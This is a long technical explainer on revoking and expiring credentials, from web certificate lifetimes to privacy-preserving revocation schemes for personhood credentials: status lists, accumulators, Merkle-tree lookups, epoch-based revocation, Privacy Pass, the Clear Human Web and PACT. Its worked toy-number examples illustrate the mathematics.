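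In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025), in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. Of the 30 authorities that took part, 25 voted in favour and none against (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*). The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*).

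As of December 2026, the move to shorter certificate lifetimes is on schedule. DigiCert moved to 199 days three weeks before the first deadline and plans to move to 99 days on 1 March 2027. Let's Encrypt is well ahead of the limits. According to its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), the default will drop from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027, and customers can choose 45 days or six. The default is due to reach 45 days by 2028, according to its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025). Industry rules don't require certificates that last a week or less to carry revocation information, so a six-day certificate can do without revocation, but its owner depends on the authority being able to renew it every few days.

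As with personhood credentials, short lifetimes help only if a thief can't renew with the stolen key alone, so the 2025 vote also reduced how long an authority may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the address, from 398 days to 10. The bank's server can pass a new check automatically in seconds, but a thief who has only the key can't.

### What carries over to people

Expiry would work just as reliably for a personhood credential, but renewal would be much harder. The bank can renew its certificate through an automatic check, whereas Alice would have to show her passport or have her eyes scanned. If the 18 million people World says it has verified had to return every 47 days, World would have to scan about 383,000 people a day. Issuers that use short-lived tokens to prove personhood therefore need a way to renew them without repeating the whole enrolment or letting a thief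 renew them.

Mass revocation would be harder for the same reason. DigiCert's customers were organisations with technical staff, and many still couldn't replace their certificates within a day. An issuer that discovered a flaw in its scanners might have to recall millions of people, some of them ill, travelling or far from the nearest scanner. If it had followed the advice to store as little as possible about them, it might not even have their email addresses.

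Web authorities largely rely on certificate holders to initiate revocation, but a personhood issuer can't. A bank may have several valid certificates at once, so an authority can issue a new one without revoking the old one. Because each person may have only one credential, a personhood issuer has to revoke the old one before it issues the new one, or at the same moment.

Soft-fail is less dangerous for personhood credentials in one respect. On the web, the browser does the checking, and the attacker may control its connection. A forum presented with a stolen personhood credential normally checks it over its own connection to the issuer, which the thief can't easily block. An outage would still force the forum to choose between accepting stolen credentials and rejecting everyone. If the holder supplies the proof of validity instead, as in stapling, the forum must require it, because a thief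 would leave it out.

A website's public name also helps its owner detect fraud. The bank can search the Certificate Transparency logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. If somebody obtains a credential with Alice's passport, she can't find it in the issuer's list of public keys, because the list has no names. She might find out only when she tries to enrol and the issuer turns her away.

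The serial number is the biggest obstacle to using web revocation methods for people's credentials. Every method of checking a web certificate, from CRLs to Clubcards, starts with the browser reading this number and looking it up. A bank can safely show the same number to every visitor, but a fixed number would let services link Alice's visits, just as showing her public key everywhere would, even if the lookup were private. A status list for people's credentials therefore has to work without the service learning which entry is hers.

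## Proving that a credential is not revoked without revealing which one it is

A published list of revoked serial numbers won't work for personhood credentials, because Alice would have to show the forum and the marketplace the same number, which they could use to match their records. Disguising the number doesn't help if the disguised version is always the same. *Verifiable Credentials with Privacy-Preserving Tamper-Evident Revocation Mechanism* (Xu, Li and Erkin, 2023) points out that one existing system looks up a hash of the credential instead, and that anyone can use the hash to match records too.

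A forum that knows Alice by a lasting pseudonym will recognise her whenever she returns, so a revocation check there does not have to hide that she has visited before. But it must not let the forum and the marketplace match their pseudonyms for her, or let the issuer learn which services she uses. Ideally, these protections would continue after the issuer revokes her credential. Many people will ask for revocation because of a theft, and they might hesitate to report it if doing so let services link their past activity.

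### Status lists

Bitstring Status List, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), and Token Status List, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), are formats for publishing the status of credentials. Both use a long row of bits that covers every credential, valid or not. Alice's credential contains the address of a list and her position in it, say 48,213. The forum downloads the list and reads the bit at that position, which is 0 if her credential is valid and 1 if the issuer has revoked it. The IETF format can also record other states, such as a temporary suspension, according to *Comparison of Credential Status Mechanisms for the Digital Wallet Ecosystem* by Germenia, Manfredi and colleagues.

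These lists are small and quick to check. Plasencia and Watanabe, in *An Analysis of Revocation Schemes for Verifiable Credentials*, give a size of 125 kB for a million credentials, or 8 kB after compression, and a checking time of 2 milliseconds.

Since the forum downloads the whole list, the issuer learns only that the forum is checking somebody on it. This protection, known as herd privacy, depends on how many credentials are on the list. Plasencia and Watanabe give 100,000 as an example of a large enough number. An issuer that put Alice on a list of her own could track where she used her credential by watching who downloaded the list.

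However large the list is, services can link Alice's visits by comparing records, because each of them sees position 48,213. A service can also keep checking the bit at that position long after Alice has left and learn when the issuer revokes her credential. Outsiders can count the revocations unless the issuer adds decoys.

Germenia and colleagues describe an alternative that resembles certificate stapling on the web. Alice fetches a signed statement that her credential is valid and shows it to the forum, which can't check the credential's status later without her help. But the statement contains a hash of her credential, so services can still recognize the same credential by comparing hashes.

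To prevent matching, an issuer can give Alice a batch of, say, 50 copies of her credential, each with its own position on the list, and she can use each copy once. Two services then see unrelated positions. For a personhood credential, all the copies would have to produce the same nullifier at a given service, or she could open 50 accounts there. The issuer knows which positions it gave her, however, so a service that shares its records with the issuer can still identify her. *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) makes this objection and adds that issuing batches takes a lot of resources. The list also needs one bit for every copy, so 10 million holders with 50 copies each would need 500 million bits, or 62.5 MB before compression.

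Batches can also make Alice's uses of her credential linkable when the issuer revokes it. The issuer doesn't know which copies she has used, so it has to change all 50 bits. Services that kept the positions she showed them will see those bits change in the same update. If the issuer revoked few other people's credentials at that time, the services can guess that the positions belong to the same person.

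### Accumulators

An accumulator lets Alice prove that her credential is on the list of valid ones without revealing which entry is hers. The accumulator is a short value that represents the whole list, and each holder has their own value, called a witness, that shows their credential is on it.

The version that Camenisch and Lysyanskaya introduced for revocation in 2002 uses remainders after division by a fixed number *n*. Take *n* = 77 and a starting value *g* = 2, and suppose that Alice's credential contains the number 3, Bob's contains 5 and Carol's contains 7. The issuer multiplies the members together and raises *g* to the result:

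2^(3 × 5 × 7) = 2^105, which leaves the remainder 43 when divided by 77.

So the accumulator is 43. To make Alice's witness, the issuer does the same calculation but leaves out her number, 3, which gives 2^35 mod 77 = 32, where "mod 77" means the remainder after division by 77. Anyone who has her number and her witness can check that raising the witness to the power of her number gives the accumulator, since 32^3 mod 77 = 43.

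Now the issuer revokes Bob's credential. Without his 5, the accumulator becomes 2^21 mod 77 = 57. Alice's old witness, 32, no longer works because 32^3 mod 77 is still 43, not 57. She needs a new witness, 2^7 mod 77 = 51, which passes because 51^3 mod 77 = 57.

She can compute this herself, without asking the issuer and without knowing Carol's number. The issuer publishes the new accumulator and the number it removed. Luijkman, Pohl and Doeland (2024), in *Privacy Friendly Revocation of Credentials*, give the method. Alice looks for whole numbers *b* and *c* such that 3*b* + 5*c* = 1, and finds *b* = 2 and *c* = −1. Her new witness is the old witness to the power *c*, multiplied by the new accumulator to the power *b*:

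32^(−1) × 57^2 mod 77 = 65 × 15 mod 77 = 51.

(Here 32^(−1) is 65, because 32 × 65 leaves a remainder of 1.) Bob can't update his witness this way. He would need whole numbers *b* and *c* such that 5*b* + 5*c* = 1, which is impossible because the left-hand side is always a multiple of 5.

A real *n* has about 617 digits and is the product of two large primes that only the issuer knows. Anyone else who found those primes could make witnesses for revoked credentials. An *n* as small as 77 would therefore be insecure, because anyone can factor it into 7 × 11.

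Alice also can't show 3 and 51 to the forum, because either number would identify her. Her phone instead sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows roughly that she knows a member and a witness that together give the current accumulator, and that this member is the number in a credential the issuer signed. Without the second condition, Bob could borrow a valid number and witness from a friend and use them with his revoked credential. Colombo (2024), in *Scalable and Privacy-Preserving Revocation of Verifiable Credentials*, designed a proof that ties the two conditions together.

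Revoking Bob's credential does not expose his past uses of it. The issuer publishes his number, but his earlier proofs never revealed it, so a service that saved those proofs cannot match them to the number. Some designs leak other information. Xu and colleagues note that the accumulator in the identity network Sovrin comes with a public list of the positions currently in use, so an observer who keeps old lists can tell when the issuer granted a credential it has just revoked.

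An issuer and a service that collude can still unmask a holder. If the issuer revokes Alice's credential, the forum can see which of its accounts can no longer prove that they are valid. This would work with any effective method of revocation, because it relies only on the result of the check. *Privacy Preserving Scalable Revocation*, which proposes an accumulator for very large systems, calls the attack unavoidable but points out that the change to the accumulator is public, so an auditor would notice a revocation made without a reason.

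### Keeping witnesses up to date

The main practical problem with accumulators is that every revocation changes the accumulator's value, so all holders have to update. In the simplest versions, adding a member also changes the value, but newer designs avoid this. The proof itself is small and fast; *Privacy Preserving Scalable Revocation* reports a 304-byte proof that takes 3 milliseconds on a modern smartphone. In Xu and colleagues' prototype, the revocation check added 43 milliseconds to presenting a credential and 31 to verifying it.

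*On Privacy-Preserving Revocation*, a post by alecolo129 on the discussion forum for Switzerland's national electronic identity (e-ID), describes simulations of updates at the Cyber-Defence Campus, a Swiss government research centre. With 10 million users and a high rate of revocation, a holder who had been offline for a month could update in less than 0.4 seconds on a laptop. The post concludes that private revocation with accumulators is practical for a national system.

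Colombo's thesis derives the figure by assuming that the issuer revokes 2% of credentials a year, spread evenly, or about 16,500 a month. Each revocation requires 80 bytes, so the holder downloads about 1.3 MB. The update takes about 0.36 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for earlier methods. It is faster mostly because the software combines thousands of updates into one calculation. A phone would probably be slower than the high-end laptop used in the test, but even ten times the delay would be tolerable for someone who had been away for a month.

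The assumption that revocations are spread evenly over time is more of a concern, because a flawed scanner could force an issuer to revoke a million credentials in one day. At 80 bytes per revocation, every remaining holder would have to download 80 MB. The issuer could instead start a new accumulator and send each remaining holder a new 48-byte witness.

Colombo proposes doing this every week in any case. Nobody would then have to catch up on more than a week's revocations, or about 4,000, which would limit the download to 320 kB and the calculation to 0.11 seconds. But holders would have to fetch a new witness every week, even if they never used their credentials, because fetching one only before visiting a service would reveal the time of the visit to the issuer.

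Ordinary updates can also reveal that two requests came from the same holder. If Alice asks for every change between version 40 and version 47, her next request will start at 47, and the issuer may be able to link the two. This is harder when there are many holders, because many requests will start at the same version. Colombo suggests that holders could also request more changes than they need. It assumes that they connect through an anonymity network such as Tor, since their internet addresses would otherwise link the requests.

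Another solution spreads the updates over two servers, which Alice can query so that neither learns which witness she wants. With about 8.4 million credentials, this took her around a millisecond of computing and less than a kilobyte of data. If the two servers collude, they can work out which witness she asked for.

The Dutch identity app Yivi already uses accumulators to revoke credentials, as Luijkman and colleagues show. In June 2026, Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis explained that the European Union's digital identity wallet did not yet use anonymous credentials, because the rules for the national identity card allow only approved cryptography, which did not include zero-knowledge proofs. The wallet's technical specifications now include anonymous credentials and single out four constructions for private revocation. In *Comparing Privacy-Preserving Revocation for the EUDI Wallet* (2026),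 Flamini, Lehmann and colleagues showed that all four can work as accumulators, measured them with figures from a live national identity scheme, and found that none was best in every respect. In Switzerland, the Cyber-Defence Campus announced a research programme on privacy-friendly technology for the e-ID that runs until 2029 (*Increased research work on the electronic identity of the Swiss Confederation*, 2026).

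### A hidden lookup

Alice could also look up her own status in a public register and prove the result without revealing where she looked. *ShadowPath* (Herbke, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Merkle tree. The issuer hashes the register's entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. Anyone can confirm that an entry belongs to the register by recomputing the hashes on the path from that entry to the root.

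In *ShadowPath*, each credential has a secret position in the register and a secret fingerprint. When the issuer revokes a credential, it writes the fingerprint at that position. Alice's phone downloads the shared data and finds her credential's position empty or occupied by another credential's fingerprint. It then proves in zero knowledge that this entry lies on a path to the forum's chosen root, and that the position belongs to the credential she is presenting. The forum learns neither the position nor the path, and the issuer receives no query specific to her.

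The proof takes longer to make than an accumulator proof. In 60 trials with a modified version of the EU's reference wallet, the median time from the forum's request to its decision was 2.258 seconds. This delay is probably acceptable when someone opens an account but would be annoying at every login. The proof's length does not grow with the number of revocations.

Herbke and colleagues assume, but have not proved, that nobody can use the public values in each presentation to tell whether two presentations came from the same credential. Somebody watching the network can also see Alice's phone download the register, which hints at when she uses her credential if she downloads it just beforehand.

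### Leaving the work to the service

These updates and proofs are difficult for a cheap smart card or a phone with a poor connection. Verifier-local revocation moves the work to the service. Boneh and Shacham gave an early formal treatment of it for group signatures, which let a member sign on behalf of a group without revealing who signed.

*Fast Revocation of Attribute-Based Credentials for Both Users and Verifiers*, by Lueks, Alpár and colleagues, describes a scheme in which each credential contains a secret revocation value *r*. Each time Alice uses her credential, her phone picks a random base *h*, sends *h* and *h*^*r*, and proves that this *r* is the one in her credential. Suppose *r* is 6 and all calculations are mod 23. On Monday her phone picks the base 4 and sends (4, 2), because 4^6 mod 23 = 2. On Tuesday it picks 9 and sends (9, 3). With realistically large numbers, nobody could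 tell that the two pairs share the same *r*.

If the issuer revokes Alice's credential, it adds 6 to a list that it sends to every service. Alice doesn't have to download anything. At her next visit, the service raises the new base to the power of each value on the list and rejects her if any result matches what she sent.

The check gets slower as the list grows, because the service has to do a separate calculation for each revoked credential. Lueks and colleagues mention that Belgium's national identity system had more than 375,000 revoked credentials for just over 10 million citizens. If each calculation took a tenth of a millisecond, the check would take more than half a minute per login.

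A worse problem is that revoking a credential lets services link its past uses. Once a service knows that Alice's value is 6, it can check the pairs it saved and find that (4, 2) and (9, 3) were both hers. If several services pool their records, they can match all her pseudonyms. Someone who reports a stolen credential would therefore lose her privacy at every service that had kept its records. For personhood credentials, this is reason enough to reject the basic version.

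### Revocation by epoch

Lueks and colleagues fix both problems by changing who chooses the base. Their scheme divides time into epochs, for example weeks, and gives each service a different base in each epoch by hashing the epoch and the service's name. Suppose the forum's base is 4 this week and 9 next week, and the marketplace's base is 3 this week. Alice then sends the forum 2 this week and 3 next week, and sends the marketplace 16 this week.

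A separate revocation authority keeps the list of secret values and never shares it with the services. In each epoch, it computes a new list for each service. If Alice's credential is on the secret list next week, the authority raises the forum's new base to the power 6 and puts the result, 3, on the forum's list. The forum only has to look up whether the value Alice sent is on its list, which takes about the same time however long the list is. It can't tell that next week's 3 and this week's 2 come from the same credential. The authority sorts each list because a service could otherwise link entries across epochs if they stayed in the same position.

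Alice's phone has to compute the bases itself. If it accepted a base from the forum, the forum could send a disguised version of an old one and undo the disguise afterwards to link her visits.

Alice sends the forum the same value throughout an epoch, so the forum can link her visits during that time. Lueks and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend epochs so short that people rarely visit a service twice in one. A service that already knows Alice by a lasting pseudonym can link her visits anyway, so she loses no further privacy by repeating the value. The scheme therefore suits personhood credentials better than the anonymous smart cards that Lueks and colleagues had in mind.

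The authority takes over much of the computation. With 10,000 services and as many revoked credentials as Belgium had, it would have to make 3.75 billion calculations per epoch. It must also keep the secret values private, because anyone with Alice's *r* can recompute what she sent to any service in any past epoch. Revocation therefore lets the authority identify a credential's past uses if services cooperate with it, but the services cannot do so alone.

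How the authority gets *r* matters even more. If only Alice knows it, only she can revoke her credential, and she needs a copy that isn't on her lost phone. Likewise, nobody else could revoke a fraudster's credential. Lueks and colleagues therefore add an escrow agent that generates and stores every holder's *r*, and releases one when it accepts the evidence for revocation. The issuer never learns the values, but the agent could trace every holder, including those whose credentials are still valid. An issuer of personhood credentials needs to be able to cancel fraudulent ones, so it would probably have to accept such an agent and the risk of tracing.

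### UPPR

*UPPR* (Universal Privacy-Preserving Revocation) by Rometsch, Lehwalder and colleagues (2025) combines changing values with the kind of compressed list that browsers use for certificates. Each credential produces tokens through a verifiable random function. The function's output looks random, but whoever has the secret key can prove that it is correct.

The issuer publishes the revoked tokens on a blockchain in a cascade of Bloom filters, each of which corrects false positives from the one before. Alice presents her current token with a zero-knowledge proof that it belongs to her credential, and the forum checks the token against the filters. She can stay offline between visits because she has no witness to update. The filters also hide how many credentials the issuer has revoked.

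In the prototype on the Ethereum blockchain, a service can check a token for free on its own computer, but checking one in a program that runs on the blockchain costs between $0.56 and $0.84. Refreshing the filters costs the issuer between $0.00002 and $0.00005 per credential. For 10 million holders, that is $200 to $500 per refresh, or up to about $180,000 a year with daily refreshes.

When the tokens change, a service can no longer follow the status of a credential it saw earlier, so later revocation should not expose past uses to it. But Herbke and colleagues report that the public code gives a credential the same token throughout an epoch. If Alice visits the forum and the marketplace in the same epoch, the two services can match her tokens. The epoch scheme of Lueks and colleagues avoids this by giving every service its own base. The issuer also presumably has to know everybody's tokens,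 because it needs to know which are valid to correct a filter's mistakes. If so, it could recognise any holder whose token a service passed on.

| Method | Holder downloads | Service learns | Issuer learns | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status list | Nothing | A fixed position that other services also see | Which services fetch the list | Until the next list | 8 kB and 2 ms for a million credentials (Plasencia and Watanabe) |
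| Status list with single-use copies | New copies when the old ones run out | A position that no other service sees | Who used a copy, if the service tells it | Until the next list | One list entry per copy |
| Accumulator | 1.3 MB after a month offline, or at most 320 kB with weekly witnesses | Only that the credential is valid | Roughly when the holder last updated | Until the service requires the new value | 0.36 s per monthly update on a laptop (Colombo) |
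| Hidden lookup | Shared register data | Only that the credential is valid, if the assumption about public values holds | Possibly when a phone fetches the data | Until the service requires the new root | 2.258 s per presentation (Herbke and colleagues) |
| Verifier-local revocation | Nothing | All saved visits, once the credential is revoked | Nothing from a visit | Until the service gets the new list | One calculation per revoked credential at every visit |
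| Revocation by epoch | Nothing | Which visits to it in one epoch belong together | Nothing, but an escrow agent can trace everyone | Up to one epoch | One lookup per visit |
| UPPR | Nothing | A token that other services see in the same epoch | Probably whose token it is, if the service passes it on | Until the next filters | Free off the blockchain, $0.56 to $0.84 on it (Rometsch and colleagues) |

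How quickly a revocation takes effect depends largely on the service. *Privacy Preserving Scalable Revocation* suggests that a high-stakes service might reject an accumulator value more than 24 hours old, while others might accept one that is a week old. A service that asks for proof only at sign-up won't detect a later revocation. If a thief used Alice's credential to join the forum on Monday and she reports the theft on Tuesday, the thief keeps the account unless the forum asks for a new proof.

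### Blocking an abusive holder without a name

A service may want to exclude a holder whose credential is valid. Plasencia and Watanabe distinguish this from revocation because it is one service's decision and has no effect elsewhere. A marketplace that identifies its users by lasting pseudonyms can block the pseudonym. But a forum where people discuss their illnesses might prefer not to know which posts come from the same person. If it lets members use a new pseudonym every day, blocking a pseudonym excludes its holder only until the next day.

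Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues designed two systems for this in the 2000s. The first, Nymble, was for websites that wanted to admit Tor users but keep out vandals. It splits the information about a visitor between two managers. One knows who Alice is, or at least her internet address, and gives her a pseudonym, but is not told which site she wants to visit. The other receives only the pseudonym and the site's name, and gives her a series of tickets, one for each short period of the day.

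Alice shows the site a different ticket in each period, and the site can't link them. If she vandalises a page, the site sends the ticket she used to the second manager, which returns a value from which the site can compute the rest of her tickets for that day and reject them. The calculation runs only forwards, so the site can't work out her earlier tickets and the block doesn't expose what she did before. The block ends at the end of the day, or after whatever period the operators have chosen. However, the two managers can identify anyone by combining their records.

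The second system, Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials (BLAC), needs no managers. Whenever somebody posts, their software leaves a tag made from a fresh base and their secret, much like the pairs in verifier-local revocation. Suppose a person with secret 8 posts abuse and leaves the pair (4, 9), since 4^8 mod 23 = 9. The forum puts this pair on its blocklist. When Alice, whose secret is 6, next wants to post, she proves in zero knowledge that raising 4 to her secret mod 23 does not give 9. The abuser can't prove this, so they can't post, but nobody finds out who they are or which other posts were theirs. Anonymous attestation in Intel chips has used a similar proof.

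However, every visitor has to prove separately that each pair on the list is not theirs. If the forum has blocked 10,000 posts, Alice has to make 10,000 such proofs before she can post, and the forum has to check them all. BLAC therefore suits a site with a short blocklist. Like a ban on a pseudonym, a BLAC block stops working if the abuser gets a replacement credential with a new secret.

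## Short-lived tokens in place of revocation lists

A forum that asks for proof at every visit can do without a revocation list if the proofs expire quickly enough. Let's Encrypt relies on quick expiry for its six-day web certificates. People are unlikely to want their eyes scanned every few days, so proof-of-personhood designs add a second credential. A user keeps a long-lived credential on their phone, uses it to collect a supply of short-lived anonymous tokens from an issuer, and shows websites only the tokens.

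### How Privacy Pass works

The standard protocol for such tokens is Privacy Pass. According to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), it dates from 2018 and was meant to reduce the number of CAPTCHAs that Cloudflare showed Tor users. Nandakumar (2026), in *Privacy Pass MoQ Auth*, lists the four parties as client, origin, issuer and attester. Here the client is Alice's browser and the origin is the forum. The attester checks that she qualifies for tokens, and the issuer signs them.

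The issuer uses a blind signature, so it never sees the token it signs. Suppose that its public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. Alice's browser picks a random token, 17, and a random number to disguise it, 2. It sends the issuer

17 × 2^3 mod 33 = 4.

The issuer signs 4 by raising it to the power of its private key, 7, and sends back the result, 4^7 mod 33 = 16. The browser divides by 2 to remove the disguise and gets 8, the issuer's signature on 17. When Alice visits the forum, her browser presents 17 and 8. The forum needs only the public key to check them, since 8^3 mod 33 = 17, so it doesn't have to contact the issuer.

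If the forum later shows the issuer this token, the issuer can't tell that it came from Alice. All it saw was 4, and a browser that had picked the token 23 and the disguise 5 would also have sent 4. Every possible token fits what the issuer saw equally well, so more computing power wouldn't help. (Real keys have hundreds of digits, and the real protocol hashes the token before signing to prevent forgery.)

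The forum keeps a list of the tokens it has accepted and rejects any it has seen before. The issuer changes its key at the end of each epoch because it can't check an expiry date inside a message it can't see. Websites then stop accepting the old key, so tokens signed with it stop working and the forum can delete its list.

The drawback is that the issuer can't cancel one person's tokens in the middle of an epoch, because it doesn't know which ones they are. Mozilla says issued tokens are hard to invalidate without either revoking everyone's or risking attacks on users' privacy. Websites can't single people out either. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft standard that builds on Privacy Pass, says it does not support lists of clients to allow or block.

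Privacy Pass is already in wide use. Since 2022, Apple has issued tokens that let its devices skip CAPTCHAs, and the search engine Kagi uses the protocol for private searches. But Porcelli points out that the issuers at Cloudflare and Apple attest to a solved puzzle or a genuine device, not to a person.

### The Clear Human Web

Porcelli's proposal, the Clear Human Web, would fill this gap with the European Union's digital identity wallet, a phone app that every member state must offer its residents for free. The wallet holds a signed record called person identification data, or PID, which must be unique within the member state. According to a European Commission paper, having a PID would be enough to indicate that a user is human, provided that a rate limit prevents reuse.

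In Porcelli's design, only the token issuer registers with the authorities and communicates with the wallet. If websites asked for the PID directly, each would have to register, and they could match the copies they received.

Once per epoch, Alice's browser requests a refill from the issuer. The issuer asks her wallet for proof that it holds a valid PID and for a pseudonym that the wallet generates for this issuer, but not for her name or any other detail. The issuer checks the PID's signature and whether the state has revoked the PID, then blind-signs *k* tokens and records only the pseudonym and the number of refills. The browser takes the issuer's public key from a published list so that the issuer cannot give Alice a unique key and recognise her tokens by it.

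When Alice visits a site, a program in front of it requests a token from an issuer the site accepts. Her browser sends one, the program checks it, and a cookie then lets her read for a limited time without spending another. The site's publishers must also prove that they are people, by getting an issuer to blind-sign the site's domain name.

Porcelli sets five requirements for the system:

- A person with a PID vouches for every visit and for every site.
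- Nobody learns from the protocol who reads or publishes what.
- Nobody can link two sessions of the same person, even if sites and issuers cooperate.
- One person can appear as at most *k* visitors on a site in each epoch.
- People may let programs use their tokens, within the same quota.

The paper then tests these requirements against seven adversaries, assuming the wallets available today.

| Adversary | What it can do | What it can't do |
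|---|---|---|
| A curious site | See which issuer vouched for a visitor | Learn who the visitor is or link sessions through tokens |
| Several sites together | Link visits from the same network address | Link them through tokens |
| A site and an issuer together | Admit machines or extra visitors, and compare the times of refills and visits | Recognise a token the issuer signed |
| The state | Learn who has tokens and how often they refill, if it runs the issuer or gets its records | See what anyone reads |
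| A person who rents out tokens | Sell access up to their own quota | Sell more than that |
| A program acting for a person | Pass as the person | Exceed the person's quota |
| Someone watching the network | See which addresses contact issuers and sites | See the tokens |

A dishonest issuer does the most damage to the count of people because it can sign tokens without checking for a PID. Every site that accepts that issuer's tokens then admits machines until the issuer's key is removed from the published list. Porcelli does not settle who should maintain this list.

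### How many visitors one person can be

If a site accepts several issuers, Alice can get tokens from each of them. Write *N* for the number of separate visitors she can be on one site in one epoch, and *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on for the issuers' quotas. Then

*N* ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + …

With two issuers that allow 20 and 30 tokens, she could appear as 50 different visitors. Porcelli also calculates how many pages a program could read this way, by multiplying *N* by the pages the site allows per minute and the length of a session in minutes. At 20 pages a minute and 30 minutes per session, a program could read 30,000 pages in 50 sessions.

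The quota has to be large because the same tokens must cover all the sites Alice visits. If she opens 40 sessions a day across the web and the epoch lasts 30 days, she needs at least 1,200 tokens. But she could use all 1,200 on one forum and appear there as 1,200 people. The system can make mass abuse harder, but it can't limit each person to one vote. The forum also can't ban her for the rest of the epoch, because it can't tell which tokens are hers.

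Even this bound does not yet apply per person, because the issuer counts tokens per pseudonym. Porcelli acknowledges that the current wallet design must let users have several pseudonyms at one issuer and delete them. A person can therefore get another *k* tokens by creating a new pseudonym and showing the PID again. The issuer could count PIDs instead, since it sees one at every refill. But it would then have to recognise people's PIDs, which the design otherwise tries to avoid, and this would stop working once wallets use a fresh copy of the PID each time.

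A proper fix requires the wallet to limit each person to one pseudonym per issuer. The wallet's official architecture keeps this limit as a long-term requirement, but the current design doesn't support it. Cryptographers have worked on suitable methods, for example in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat, 2025). A person with several wallets would still have several pseudonyms unless the limit were tied to the PID.

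Porcelli's ideal version has no tokens and no issuer. Alice's phone would prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid PID and would compute a pseudonym from the PID, the site and the epoch, much like a nullifier that changes every epoch. She would count as exactly one visitor on each site, and a site could ban her until the epoch ended. She would also connect through Tor to hide her network address. However, if wallets adopted zero-knowledge proofs before the pseudonyms, an issuer would have nothing left to count, so the limit on tokens would disappear.

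### Choosing the length of an epoch

Suppose a thief copies the tokens from Alice's browser but can't get new ones. With an epoch of *E* days, tokens stolen at a random moment stay usable for *E*/2 days on average. An issuer with *H* holders has to handle *H*/*E* refills a day, so halving the exposure doubles the daily refills. The table shows this for an issuer of World's size, with 18 million holders.

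| Epoch | Average time stolen tokens work | Refills per day | Refills per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 600,000 | 7 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 2.6 million | 30 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 18 million | 208 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 432 million | 5,000 |

Shortening a token's lifetime from 30 days to one day takes 30 times as many refills, but this is much more practical than scanning people's eyes 30 times as often, because a refill needs only an exchange between a phone and a server.

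If the thief has Alice's phone and can unlock the wallet, the thief can also refill it until she reports the theft and the state revokes her PID. The last tokens then work until the end of the epoch. If the state revokes the PID *D* days after the theft and an epoch lasts *E* days, the average exposure is about *D* + *E*/2 days. With a delay of three days, shortening the epoch from 30 days to one reduces the exposure from 18 days to three and a half. Shortening it further to an hour saves less than half a day. Once epochs are down to about a day, making thefts easier to report probably helps more than shortening them further.

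Short-lived tokens still require revocation lists. The issuer must check at every refill whether the state has revoked the PID, though the thousands of websites that accept its tokens don't have to.

Short epochs also make everyone more dependent on the issuer. A six-hour server outage would lock everyone out if tokens last an hour, but few people would notice it if tokens last a month.

### What the timing of refills reveals

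The issuer can't recognise the tokens it signed, but it knows when each pseudonym refilled. Suppose a million people refill in an epoch, 12 of them in the minute before Alice visits the forum. If her browser refills at 14:02 and spends a token there at 14:03, the issuer and the forum can compare times and narrow the candidates from a million to 12. If she also logs in to an account, the forum can link her visits, and a second visit soon after a refill would probably leave only her.

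Porcelli proposes that the browser refill its tokens before it needs them. This works less well at the start of an epoch. The issuer publishes a new key only when the old one expires, so nobody can get tokens for the new epoch in advance, and people who go online straight away have to refill just before their first visit. With daily epochs this could happen every day, so although short epochs reduce the harm from theft, they may make people easier to trace.

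Storing tokens has a drawback too. A stored token isn't tied to any site, because Alice's browser doesn't know in advance where it will use it. A dishonest forum could take the token she gives it and use it at the marketplace, which has not seen it before. Her browser could prevent this by requesting a token that works only at the forum, but it would have to do so when she visits, so the issuer would learn the time of the visit. Porcelli makes stored tokens the default because a reused token reveals nothing about Alice and uses up only part of her quota at the other site.

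### PACT and MoLE

Mozilla's own proposal is called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard* (Tarre, 2026) reported in June that Cloudflare and the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge are developing it together and plan to submit it for standardisation. PACT needs no identity document. Any website can act as an "anchor" and give Alice a batch of tokens called endorsements if it has a relationship with her that would be costly to fake in bulk, such as a paid subscription or an account with a verified phone number.

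Suppose Alice's VPN provider is an anchor. When she first visits the forum, her browser spends an endorsement and receives a credential from the forum's "moderator", which is usually the forum itself. The moderator learns that the endorsement came from one of the anchors it trusts, but not which one. In Porcelli's system, by contrast, each token identifies its issuer, which could reveal Alice's country if each member state has its own issuer.

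The credential contains a hidden counter. Each time Alice's browser presents it, the moderator learns only whether the counter is above a threshold. The moderator can raise or lower the counter without seeing its value, and it sends back an updated credential. Each credential works only once, so the moderator can revoke Alice's access by not returning a new one. This needs no revocation list and doesn't reveal who she is. If the moderator covers several sites, she loses access to all of them.

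However, the moderator has to act while it is dealing with Alice. If it discovers on Tuesday that a comment from Monday was fraudulent, it can't tell which credential the commenter now holds. Alice also can't ask it to cancel a credential on a stolen phone, because it can't recognise that credential. The anchor could stop giving the thief new endorsements, but the credentials the thief already had would keep working until the moderator lowered their counters, refused an update or changed its keys.

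MoLE, a set of drafts by PACT's engineers, describes the underlying protocols. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) gives a formula for the damage a malicious user can do. A user who has *E* endorsements and can make *X* requests before the moderator cuts off a credential can make *X* × *E* requests in total. With 100 requests and five endorsements, that is 500. PACT limits the volume of abuse but doesn't count people, because those with many accounts and subscriptions will have more endorsements than others.

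Schlesinger and colleagues also discourage browsers from fetching an endorsement only when a moderator asks for one, because the two events are then close together in time and the anchor may well know Alice by name. They suggest that a browser wait before presenting a new credential. Otherwise, a moderator could guess from the delay that the credential and the visit belong together, and could even slow down its own replies to make the connection clearer.

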